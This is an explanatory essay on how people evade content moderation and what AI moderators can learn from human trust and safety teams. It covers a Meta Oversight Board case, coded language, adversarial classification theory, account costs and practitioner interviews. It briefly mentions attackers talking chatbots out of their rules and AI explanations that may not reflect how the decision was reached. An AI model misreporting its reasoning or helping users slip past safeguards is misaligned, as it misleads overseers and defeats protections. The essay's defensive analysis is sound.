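# What AI Moderation Can Learn from Human Trust-and-Safety Teams about Evasion

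## How moderation works and how people evade it

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on posts that break them. In most large companies, this is the job of a trust and safety team, which also writes the rules, handles appeals and investigates organised abuse. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, distinguishes this work from computer security by whether the attacker makes the system do something its engineers never intended. A hacker who breaks into a database does this, whereas a harasser can cause harm by sending messages through a system that is working as intended.

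People who abuse a service learn what gets removed, and some evade moderation by changing what they post so that moderators miss it. Trust and safety teams have spent some two decades adapting to this evasion. Software now does much of these teams' work. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, the group's York and McSherry (2026) no longer expected it to be temporary.

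The term "trust and safety" emerged between 1999 and 2010, with eBay an early adopter, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted buyers and sellers to police one another, while Meg Whitman, who led the company as it became a public corporation, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues that the new department reconciled the two approaches by presenting company control as protection for users, and that other platforms then adopted the model. Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had such a team. Early efforts dealt mainly with bulk spam accounts, and TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* notes that appeals were often an afterthought. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had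 hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, describe subsequent layoffs and a drift from safety work towards compliance paperwork.

### One post, from report to reversal

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. The post drew about 300 views. Its path through Facebook's moderation pipeline is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta created to review selected content decisions, traced nearly every step in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022).

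Moderation starts when a content policy team writes a policy. TSPA's *Content Moderation Simulation* explains that policies often come in two versions, a public overview for users and a detailed internal document for the people applying it. Meta's public rule banned "praise" of designated terrorist organisations but allowed reporting on them. The internal guidance defined praise so broadly that it covered content which "seeks to make others think more positively about" such a group. If a user's intention was unclear, the default was removal. That wording put a newspaper's post at risk of removal if it reported good news from the Taliban.

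Detection can begin with a user's report, a classifier (a model trained to score content for likely violations) or a hash match, in which software compares a file's fingerprint with those of known violating files. Reports come late because people have to notice the content first, and by then, as Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* points out, many others have seen it. In the newspaper's case, a reader clicked "report post" but never finished the form. The click alone triggered a classifier, which marked the post as a possible violation and sent it to a person.

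Software also assigns posts to reviewers and sets the order of review. In November 2024, before its 2026 move to AI review, Meta listed three factors that set the order: how severe the potential harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The assignment also depends on language, so the newspaper's post went to an Urdu speaker. Meta gives its reviewers a standard layout for each type of content, a searchable copy of the rules and a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. The tool can highlight the word "Taliban", but the reviewer still has to judge whether the sentence around it is news.

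The reviewer removed the post the same day. A reviewer who was unsure could have escalated it to a colleague with more expertise or authority. But Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because doing so introduces subjectivity and bias and is hard to do at scale. Reviewers also did not have to record any reason beyond the category of violation. Meta could not explain why they had got this one wrong when the Board asked.

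Meta treated every violation of this policy as severe, so the penalties were automatic. The page's administrator received a standard strike and a severe one, could not create public content for three days, and could not broadcast live or use advertising tools for a longer period. The page also received two strikes.

The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first. The post then entered Meta's queue for removals likely to be mistaken, which an automated score puts in order of priority. No one reviewed it there because its score was too low and fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on the queue. Meta looked at the post again only after the Board selected the case. It then decided that the post was ordinary reporting and restored it on 25 February.

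Quality checks are meant to catch such errors without an outside body. A second reviewer or a dedicated team re-examines a sample of past decisions, or managers slip already-decided cases into the normal queue to see how reviewers handle them. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes both methods, for human and automated decisions. The findings should then be used to improve the policy. In this case they came from the Oversight Board, which told Meta to narrow the internal definition of praise, to make clear that news reports may contain positive statements, and to put more people on the mistaken-removals queue in every language. Because the Board picks its cases, this one shows how an error can survive several checks but is little evidence of how often that happens.

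Frontline reviewers mostly see one post at a time, and some abuse can't be recognized from a single post. Stamos and colleagues describe an invented company where a manager, re-checking a random sample, notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children. The videos are suggestive but don't break any rules, and the manager has no access to data that would link the accounts. An investigator with that access compares phone numbers, internet addresses and device identifiers and finds that all the accounts come from one phone. She gets permission to read their private messages, which point to child exploitation. The company disables the accounts, reports the case and rewrites its guidelines. Their textbook presents this as an ideal that real companies often fall short of. Still, the example shows how account-level enforcement, which is action against the person or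 network behind the content, can catch abuse even when each post looks acceptable.

### Three kinds of disguise

Suppose a film forum bans spoilers. A member who wants to give away the ending has several ways around the moderators.

- **Coded language.** Regulars start calling the hero's death "the picnic". Anyone in on the joke understands a post about the picnic, and a moderator looking for "dies" does not.
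- **Benign framing.** The member posts the real ending as "a bit of fan fiction I wrote". The content is unchanged, and the label claims an exception that the rules grant to fiction.
- **Media alteration.** The member edits a leaked still from the last scene until it no longer matches the copy the moderators have on file.

Framing is hard to moderate because most of the frames are genuine. The Hyderabad newspaper really was reporting news. In one training scenario from TSPA's simulation, a user's video shows the flag of ISIS, the jihadist group, behind commentary that condemns the group. Moderators will remove that video if they ignore context, but if they accept any claimed context, they will let through propaganda that carries a disclaimer.

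Disguise is also poor evidence of bad intent. A nurse writing about breast cancer screening may respell "breast" because she expects a filter to delete the post. This is algospeak, coded language that people use to get past automated moderation, often without breaking any rule. After two strikes for a news item, the newspaper's administrator would have had good reason to avoid the word "Taliban" next time. Honest users learn to disguise their posts when moderators wrongly remove them, and their odd spellings then make it harder to spot people who are hiding violations. A moderator that treats every respelling as a violation makes this problem worse by wrongly removing more posts.

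### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an action against content that broke no rule, such as the removal of the newspaper's post. A false negative is a violation that stays up. False positives lower precision, which is the share of flagged items that are violations, and false negatives lower recall, which is the share of violations that the moderator flags. The invented figures below describe a service with 100,000 posts a day, before and after a new code word lets 200 more violations through.

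| | Before the code word | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among 100,000 posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations flagged | 800 | 600 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 200 | 400 |
| Harmless posts flagged (false positives) | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 800 of 1,200 = 67% | 600 of 1,000 = 60% |
| Recall | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 600 of 1,000 = 60% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 99.4% | 99.2% |

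The last row hardly changes, although the number of missed violations has doubled. A moderator that flagged nothing would score 99%. The European Union requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) objects that the literal figure is close to meaningless where violations are rare, and that the law does not specify what to measure it against.

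Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a team re-reviews posts it has flagged. To estimate recall, it has to search the posts it approved. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain about two missed violations before the code word and about four after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Teams therefore often weight their samples towards areas of concern, which requires some idea of where to look. Appeals take less effort to collect, but people whose violations were missed have no reason to appeal, so appeals are informative mainly about false positives, as TSPA notes.

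### From trained classifiers to models that read the policy

The earliest automated moderation used keyword filters and hashes to look for exact matches, so small alterations defeated it. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify trace the later steps in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). The next step was to train classifiers on thousands of posts that people had labelled according to the policy. A classifier adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit the labels, then scores each new post, and the platform sets thresholds for acting on the scores. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the usual division of labour, in which software acts alone where a violation is highly likely and leaves cases that need context to people.

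Such a classifier never receives the policy. It infers the rule from what the labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains when presenting an alternative. The newer kind of AI moderator is a language model that receives the policy text with every post. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the example template also includes the account's name. The model returns a label, a probability and its written reasoning. The system flags the post when *p*, the probability of a violation given that input, reaches the platform's threshold, *τ*. Lowering *τ* catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts.

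A moderation model that reads a written policy can be updated quickly when people find new ways to evade the rules. Once a team learns what a coded term like "the picnic" means, it can add a sentence to the policy the same afternoon, whereas a classifier would need new examples and retraining. Someone still has to learn what the term means, though. A model that receives only a post, a policy and an account name is also no more able than a frontline reviewer to link a dozen accounts to one phone.

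OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Google researchers (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), describes the same arrangement across the industry, with large models kept for grey areas such as sarcasm and coded harassment. This saves money, but disguised content that the small classifier misses may never reach the large model.

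Palla and colleagues warn that switching a policy from paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that small rewordings can flip decisions on unchanged posts. It proposes keeping a library of decided cases and updating those cases when the policy changes. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but few would change a decision because the policy had been reformatted.

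Policy-reading models give reasons for their decisions, which Meta's reviewers did not have to do. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has models explain each decision and quote the policy passages behind it. These explanations would have helped the Board, up to a point. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, the Google survey warns that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision, and that fluent writing makes human moderators more likely to accept wrong explanations.

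### Moderating a chatbot

Everything so far concerns platform moderation, which deals with what users post for others to see. Chatbot safeguards check what users ask an AI model and what it answers. The same models can do both jobs, but the conditions differ enough that a result from one may not hold for the other.

Some people who see a public post will object to it, but the only reader of a harmful answer in a private chat may be the person who asked for it, who will not report it. A platform can also consult replies, reports, an account's history and its links to other accounts. A chatbot's safeguard can use the conversation, often in full, but has little information about what the user does with the answer. A platform can remove a post hours later, though some people will have seen it by then, whereas a chatbot's safeguard has to act before or during the reply to prevent harm.

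The main difference is that the chatbot itself writes the harmful text. Its developer can train it to refuse, and can check the answer as well as the request, as Meta's Llama Guard models do. Attackers therefore try to talk the model out of its rules, usually without any overt abuse for a filter to catch. Kath and colleagues cite ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot queries, on which classifiers trained on standard social media data did poorly.

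### What to keep

AI moderation plainly doesn't need some parts of the human pipeline. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* lists on-site counsellors and tools that blur images and mute videos, which are there because the work harms reviewers. It is harder to tell whether other practices still matter. Meta told its reviewers not to infer intent because thousands of them would infer it differently. It is unclear whether having one model make all the decisions removes that inconsistency, or whether the model would judge the same intent differently when the wording changes. Escalation might matter because specialists know more, or only because frontline reviewers had seconds to decide. The question for each practice is whether it improves detection, corrects mistakes, or existed only because the reviewers were human.

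## Theory: moderation against an opponent who adapts

A team usually tests a new classifier on old posts held out of training. The score predicts future performance only if future posts resemble the old ones, and once the classifier starts removing posts, people have a reason to write different ones. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to select applicants. Parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books, and the number then becomes a poor predictor.

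Retraining on newer data only partly solves the problem. Standard methods for handling data that change over time assume the change is independent of the classifier. In moderation, people adapt to the classifier, so each new version prompts a new response.

### The spam game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the filter's designer and a spammer. The filter learns how common each word is in spam and in ordinary mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a message. The spammer can alter a message to get it through, but he loses something with every change, and too many changes can leave an advertisement unable to sell the product. He looks for the set of changes that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than his gain from delivery.

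The designer moves first and trains a filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer, who knows exactly how this filter works, then alters his spam in the way that serves him best. The designer, who knows the spammer's costs and expects those changes, deploys a second filter. For each incoming message, this second filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

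The researchers simulated the game on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. The first filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer responded and all 481 afterwards. The second filter missed 93. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the first filter missed 408 and the second missed 164.

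That recovery rests on strong assumptions, above all that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge. They also showed that he doesn't need perfect knowledge, because their algorithms can learn enough about a simple filter to evade it. The designer's job is harder, because it requires predicting how the attacker will respond.

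The game also assumes that only spammers alter their messages. On a social platform this is false, as the nurse who respells "breast" shows.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added innocent-looking words, which became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words until they looked innocent again, and went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels. A moderation team could set off the same cycle by retiring an old rule because nobody seems to break it any more. The researchers expected such filters to always need regular human intervention, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

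### When the evader moves last

Hardt and colleagues model evasion as a game in which the evader moves last. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant sees it and decides whether to change what he submits. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance if making it takes less than 2 from his payoff. Jury wants to classify him as he was before the change.

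If Jury knows the cost of each change, it should raise its threshold. Suppose each book costs 0.1. A household will then buy up to 19 books to get a child admitted, so a school that wants homes with more than 100 books should ask for 120. This works, but an honest household with 110 books now has to buy ten more. Stricter moderation likewise gives honest users whose posts fall near the line a reason to edit them.

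Raising the bar is close to optimal when costs have this simple form. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a related assumption, that it is intractable even to find a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. These worst-case results don't rule out filters that work well in practice, but they suggest that a team should plan for repeated repairs, because it probably can't compute an evasion-proof filter in advance.

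Hardt and colleagues caution against relying on secrecy, because details leak and outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

They tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave each change a penalty based on what a spammer would lose by making it. Removing a web link has a high penalty because the link is often the point of the message, while changing the number of words has a low one. A classifier that took these penalties into account beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the evasion, and they call their penalty values "rather arbitrary".

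*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of game to social media. Its users want to join a harmful trend and edit their posts just enough to comply with the rules. A filter restrains the most people when many posts lie near its threshold, but a threshold there also removes many posts. The researchers tested this only on synthetic data. In the model, an edit that brings a violating post within the rules is a good outcome, which is reasonable if someone deletes an insult. But if they respell the insult, the post may pass the filter with its meaning intact.

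### The attack and response cycle

These games have a few well-defined moves, while real moderation runs continuously. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook's defences against phishing, spam and fake accounts worked in practice. It divides the contest into a cycle of four phases, of which the attacker controls the first two and the defender the last two.

| Phase | What is happening | Defender's aim | How |
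|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Abuse spreads and the defender has not noticed | Shorten | User reports, software that looks for unusual patterns |
| Detect | The defender has noticed and is preparing a response | Shorten | Tools for building and deploying new rules quickly |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Lengthen | Hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Lengthen | Relying on signals that are expensive to change |

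Early phishing messages on Facebook had predictable subject lines, which the company filtered. The attackers then broke up their text with punctuation and images. Facebook turned to user reports and the network addresses that messages came from, so the attackers had to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. This second defence was harder to get round because new addresses are expensive, whereas rewording a message takes almost no effort.

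Speed matters because abuse can grow exponentially. In one phishing attack, each stolen account sent more phishing messages, and Facebook's system didn't detect the attack until the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would rather act today with a 2% false-positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. That trade-off makes sense for phishing, but it is a poor argument for hurrying a decision on a newspaper post with 300 views.

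AI moderators that read a written policy will probably shorten the Detect phase, because teams can update them quickly, but they do less to shorten the Attack phase.

The paper's account of the cycle leaves out a drawback of hiding the response. Facebook let suspected phishers keep seeing their own messages but hid those messages from the recipients. A wrongly suspected user doesn't find out either, and so has no reason to appeal. Telling users why a post came down has the opposite drawback, because evaders may also learn from the explanation.

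### Twelve tries

An evader can usually try more than once. Suppose a moderator has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, regardless of what happened on the others. If an evader tries twelve times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46%.

If the platform closes an account after three blocked tries, the chance of a success falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14% per account. But an evader with four accounts has twelve tries again, which brings the chance back to 46%.

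The calculation also depends on the tries being independent, which they seldom are. The table adds two more invented cases. In one, the evader learns from each block, and his chance of success rises five percentage points a try, from 5% on the first to 60% on the twelfth. In the other, he repeats one disguise against a moderator that always gives the same answer.

| | At least one success in 3 tries | At least one success in 12 tries |
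|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, 5% each | 14% | 46% |
| Evader learns from each block | 27% | 99% |
| Same disguise every time | 5% | 5% |

Closing accounts doesn't erase what the evader has learned, so in the second case the figure is 99% whether he uses one account or four. Moderators therefore have a strong reason to limit what he can learn from each block as well as how many tries he gets.

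### What a lost account costs

Closing an account is a penalty, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyzes when penalties deter. In its example, an applicant loses 0.6 units of payoff by meeting a standard honestly or 0.2 by faking a figure, plus another 2 if the fake is caught. If checks catch 5% of fakes, the average loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If they catch 40%, the average loss is 1.0, so the applicant does better by being honest.

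A rate of 20% would be enough here, because 0.2 × 2 equals the 0.4 that faking saves. Checks also produce some false accusations, so checking more than deterrence requires does net harm. Rare detection with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent detection with light ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers heavy penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare prefers light ones. The Hyderabad newspaper bore this kind of harm when it received automatic penalties for a news item.

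The heaviest penalty a platform can impose on most evaders is the loss of their account, which deters them only as much as the account is worth to them. New accounts are worth very little. Opening one typically requires entering a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, December 2025) gives average prices per verification of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok. Across platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. When the researchers used these vendors to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another.

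With a 14% chance per account, an evader needs about seven accounts for each success. The verifications cost about 70 cents at $0.10 each, or about $35 at the Japanese price. Sharing a phone number between accounts lowers the cost further. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older published prices of $0.14 to $0.42 for a SIM card and assumes that each card can verify five accounts, or 3 to 8 cents an account. If the platform closes one of the five, the other four still work, but the evader has to buy another card if it closes every account on the number.

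Established accounts are worth far more than fresh ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined about 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Losing an established account would hurt an evader, but it would also hurt an honest user whose account the platform closed by mistake. Closing accounts therefore does little to deter people who use fresh ones, but severely penalizes long-standing users.

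### A code must stay readable

Disguise also makes a post harder for its audience to understand, a problem that better tools can't entirely remove. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that as a writer disguises more of a message, the moderator becomes less likely to detect it but fewer readers can follow it. They suppose that an evader chooses the level of disguise *d* that maximises *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*), where *U* is the share of readers who understand and *D* is the chance of detection. A light disguise that 80% of readers understand and the moderator catches half the time scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A heavy one that 30% understand and the moderator catches a tenth of the time scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

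To test this, the researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways, including code words, respellings, abbreviations and emoji. They applied each type of disguise at five levels, from about 10% of the words to about 50%, starting with the words that mattered most for detection. This gave 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. The reconstruction task was a stand-in for human understanding.

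Detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and reconstruction fell in 33. The type of disguise generally mattered more than the model. With code words, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed half the items once about 2.7 words had changed (another table in the paper gives 3.7). But its reconstruction fell below half at 0.85 words, so on this measure the code became hard to understand well before it evaded detection. Reconstruction failed before detection in all seven models. One kind of respelling stayed readable but gave little protection, since GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of those items at the highest level of disguise.

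With another kind of respelling, three of the models missed half the items after three or four changed words, while their reconstruction never fell below half in the range tested. The fitted curves are rougher here, but the result still shows that the trade-off doesn't always protect the moderator.

The code-word result is also weaker than it looks. The models had to judge the whole sentence in the detection task but recover exact words in the reconstruction task, and a person can often understand a sentence without identifying the word a code replaces. The study had no human readers and used only English sentences on one subject. Its models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026.

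The biggest gap is shared background. The regulars on the film forum already know what "the picnic" means, though a stranger couldn't work it out. Fillies and colleagues accept that a group with more in common can use heavier disguise and still understand each other. The limit on disguise should therefore constrain people who want to reach strangers, such as someone spreading health misinformation, much more than a closed group that has already learned its code. Shared background also gives moderators a reason to push evaders from loose paraphrase towards formal codes, because evaders have to teach each new code to their audience, and a moderator may be able to learn it at the same time.

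### From theory to practice

If these models are roughly right, a moderator's score on old posts will overstate how well it does once people adapt to it. The gap should appear in an adaptive test, where the attacker revises each attempt after seeing the moderator's response. Researchers have since run such tests on AI moderators. Account-level enforcement should work better than judging posts one at a time, because a limit on tries works only if it still applies when the person switches accounts. Escalation to people should matter most for new kinds of disguise, since the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues could adjust in advance only for the kinds of change its designers had described.

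Theory can't establish how large any of these effects are, because the gain from delivering spam, the loss from removing a link and the 5% success rate are all assumptions. Evaders in most of the models also choose their best response, whereas a real user may give up after one block or copy a friend's trick without testing it.

The success rate per try is especially hard to measure. A platform can log the tries it blocks, but the successful ones are hidden among its approvals, which also makes recall hard to measure. A red team knows when it has succeeded, but its success rate depends on its skill and patience, which may be very different from those of the people who evade the platform's rules.

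## What moderation teams say they do: interviews and operating guides

Dalvi and colleagues could train their spam filter on emails that were already labelled. A moderation team facing a new code word has no labelled examples, because it doesn't yet know that the word has a hidden meaning. Little has been published about how teams get from there to a working rule, and the best sources are the people who do the work. Some have described it to researchers or in essays, and volunteers with long experience in the field wrote a guide, TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum*.

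Moderation teams' accounts of their work can reveal methods and habits that appear in no policy document. They are much weaker evidence that the methods work, because reviewers rarely learn about the violations they approved, and none of these sources compares a team that used a method with one that didn't.

### Five workshops on attackers and defenders

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts from companies, universities and civil society. The researchers held one six-hour workshop for each of five fields of abuse between March 2024 and January 2025, in Asia, Europe and North America. Participants wrote down memorable experiences with generative AI and changes they expected in their field, then discussed how attackers might use the technology.

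Four of the study's five researchers work at Google, and every workshop took place in a Google office. A researcher gave each group a lesson on generative AI before the group discussed the future. In the last main exercise, the researchers asked participants for an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduced harm in their field.

The study's main finding is that generative AI helps both attackers and defenders. The evidence about attackers is better, because participants had already seen much of what they described. A child safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Others described scammers who could supervise many automated conversations at once, and propagandists who could publish in languages they don't speak.

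The violent extremism group said the most about evasion. Its members had seen propaganda presented as anime or jokes. They had also seen generated landscapes containing fragments of familiar propaganda, which followers recognised and moderation systems missed. Such a picture can combine coded language, benign framing and media alteration. Some of this material breaks no rule by itself but leads viewers to more explicit material elsewhere. It is hard to write a rule against this material because many people who repost it may simply find it funny.

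Participants hoped that AI would help defenders by detecting abuse at scale, speeding up investigations, sparing reviewers the worst material and guiding users through reporting and appeals. Kelley and colleagues call this potential largely unrealised, and the story exercise encouraged optimism. Participants disagreed about whether AI would ever handle cases that depend on context. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so these doubts may now be more out of date than the complaints about staffing.

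The five groups expected quite different things.

| Field | What participants expected of generative AI | What they wanted for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | A flood of new images that overwhelms systems built to match known ones | Detection of unseen material, and easier data exchange between hotlines, police and companies |
| Election integrity | A modest change, since false claims were already beyond control | More platform support and records of where content came from |
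| Hate and harassment | More attackers and more targets, against defences that were already failing | Moderation that understands coded language and cultural context |
| Scams | A faster arms race in which both sides gain | Better investigations, and data sharing with banks and telecoms companies |
| Violent extremism | Help for attackers at most stages, from propaganda to planning | Ways to disrupt those stages, and clearer policies on borderline content |

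Because each field had only one group, some of these differences may reflect who took part. But the child safety and scams groups had a concrete reason to disagree. Matching against known images fails when every image is new, whereas anti-scam teams already used AI against opponents who changed their methods. Kelley and colleagues conclude that a practice that succeeds in one field may not transfer to another, which could be a problem for platforms that use the same workflow for all five.

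### How a team learns a new code

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran six online workshops with 33 practitioners in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. One participant, Meta researcher Mark Handel, said that "coded language can evolve faster than people can detect it". No published guide describes the whole process of catching up with new coded language, but practitioners have described most of the parts.

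Frontline reviewers are well placed to notice the code first because they see the most content, but a civil society participant told Blackwell that reviewers feel they have no voice. Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar of moderation work who had also worked at Twitter, said employees of outsourcing firms didn't seem free to speak openly when clients visited. Managers can also look for indirect signs. TSPA's *Policy Development* suggests reviewing a rule when reviewers escalate more borderline cases, ask more questions about it or become less accurate.

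Outside groups notice codes too. The same civil society participant, from the Middle East, had brought together groups from several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook. They worked unpaid and never saw the company apply the lists. Facebook had said it would build the terms into its language models, so it may have used them without telling anyone. Even if it did, the people who knew the terms best couldn't tell which entries were working or needed correction.

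Next, someone has to work out what the term means, and companies employ regional and subject specialists to do this. *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026) offers some evidence on when a specialist is necessary. It examines toxic algospeak (coded language that conveys harm) in 13,780 posts with high evasion scores, drawn from 721,236 Reddit climate discussions. General audiences can recognise that a label is a euphemism, but doing so doesn't seem to make the post less harmful. Recognising that a post misuses scientific jargon takes expertise, and was associated with 16.5% less harm.

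A language model assessed the harm in that study, and its assessments agreed substantially with an expert consensus (kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 16.5% is therefore a difference in estimated harm, which may not match what readers experienced. Agarwal and Falade recommend educating users about euphemisms and sending misused jargon to subject experts. A private code such as the film forum's "the picnic" fits neither category well, because a stranger sees no euphemism in it and it contains no science to check. The team therefore needs someone who knows the forum.

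The team should then test its interpretation before acting on it. Suppose a specialist reads all 200 forum posts containing "picnic" and finds that 40 give away the film's ending. A rule against the word would have a precision of 20%. If the rule covers only threads about the film, it might catch 50 posts, 36 of them spoilers. Precision rises to 72%, and the rule misses only four of the 40 spoilers. TSPA notes that companies sometimes launch a rule provisionally to collect this kind of data, and may not announce it until they decide to adopt it.

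Once the team confirms its interpretation, it updates its guidance. Companies often keep lists of slurs, banned groups or prohibited goods separate from the policy that refers to them, so they can change enforcement by adding an entry without changing the policy. TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* adds that some terms need guidance specific to one language or region, because a word can be a joke in Portuguese but not in English.

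Reviewers still have to hear about the update. A written notice may be enough for a small change. For a larger one, a company that uses outsourcing firms often trains a few instructors, who then train the reviewers. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls coded language that shifted weekly. At that pace, some guidance would be out of date by the time everyone had learned it. An AI moderator that reads the policy with each post would remove the delay in informing reviewers, but not the earlier delays.

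The guides contain little about retiring a code. TSPA describes lists that change when a government adds or removes a terrorist group, and annual policy audits, but gives no test for when a slang term has stopped being a code. If the term stays on the list after evaders have moved on, the moderator keeps removing innocent posts about picnics, but if the team deletes the entry, evaders can return to the old word, as the simulated spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' work. A sensible compromise would be to stop automatic removals, keep the entry on file and occasionally check a few posts containing the word.

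### How a case moves up

Reviewers escalate some cases because the rules require it. In TSPA's sample guidance, for example, a reviewer who finds a nude photo of a child deletes it and escalates the case for investigation. Reviewers also escalate cases when they can't tell how a rule applies. Other escalations come from outside the review queue, from governments, advocacy groups or a company's own executives.

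TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes who handles such cases without prescribing an order. Together with its guide to policy, it suggests a path like this:

1. A frontline reviewer, often employed by an outsourcing firm, applies a standard procedure and passes on what the procedure can't settle.
2. A regional expert or an investigator, usually a direct employee, looks at the case with more context. These specialists handle tens or hundreds of cases where the frontline handles thousands, and may contact the police.
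3. A risk team takes high-priority cases and looks for the cause of the failure as well as settling the case.
4. The policy team, or the legal team in a company without one, decides whether the rule needs to change.

In this arrangement, reviewers and investigators can propose a new rule but can't adopt one. This keeps decisions consistent, but the people who understand a new evasion tactic have to persuade someone else to act on it. Every exception the policy team writes down is another rule for reviewers to remember. Reviewers most need discretion when something new appears, and TSPA warns that very detailed guidance leaves them less of it.

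The guides are vague about review deadlines. TSPA tells managers to ask whether content needs review within a given number of hours and whether the team must work around the clock, but it sets no time limit for any level of severity. It mentions crisis response as one purpose of a review team but gives no crisis procedure. An AI company therefore can't copy its deadlines from these guides. A practitioner at Twitter told Blackwell that a scammer who expects three days before enforcement is likely to think the scam worth the effort. Deadlines should therefore depend on how quickly the abuse benefits the abuser or does damage. The team should also decide whether to leave an ambiguous post up while it waits for review.

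Moderation teams also receive cases outside the formal path. Handel and Del Harvey, who once ran trust and safety at Twitter, mapped how moderation works in practice and included a priority route for "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite". The civil society participant who compiled the term lists also belonged to Meta's network of trusted partners, outside organisations that can contact the company directly. The participant told Blackwell that some death and rape threats stayed up unless a partner escalated them.

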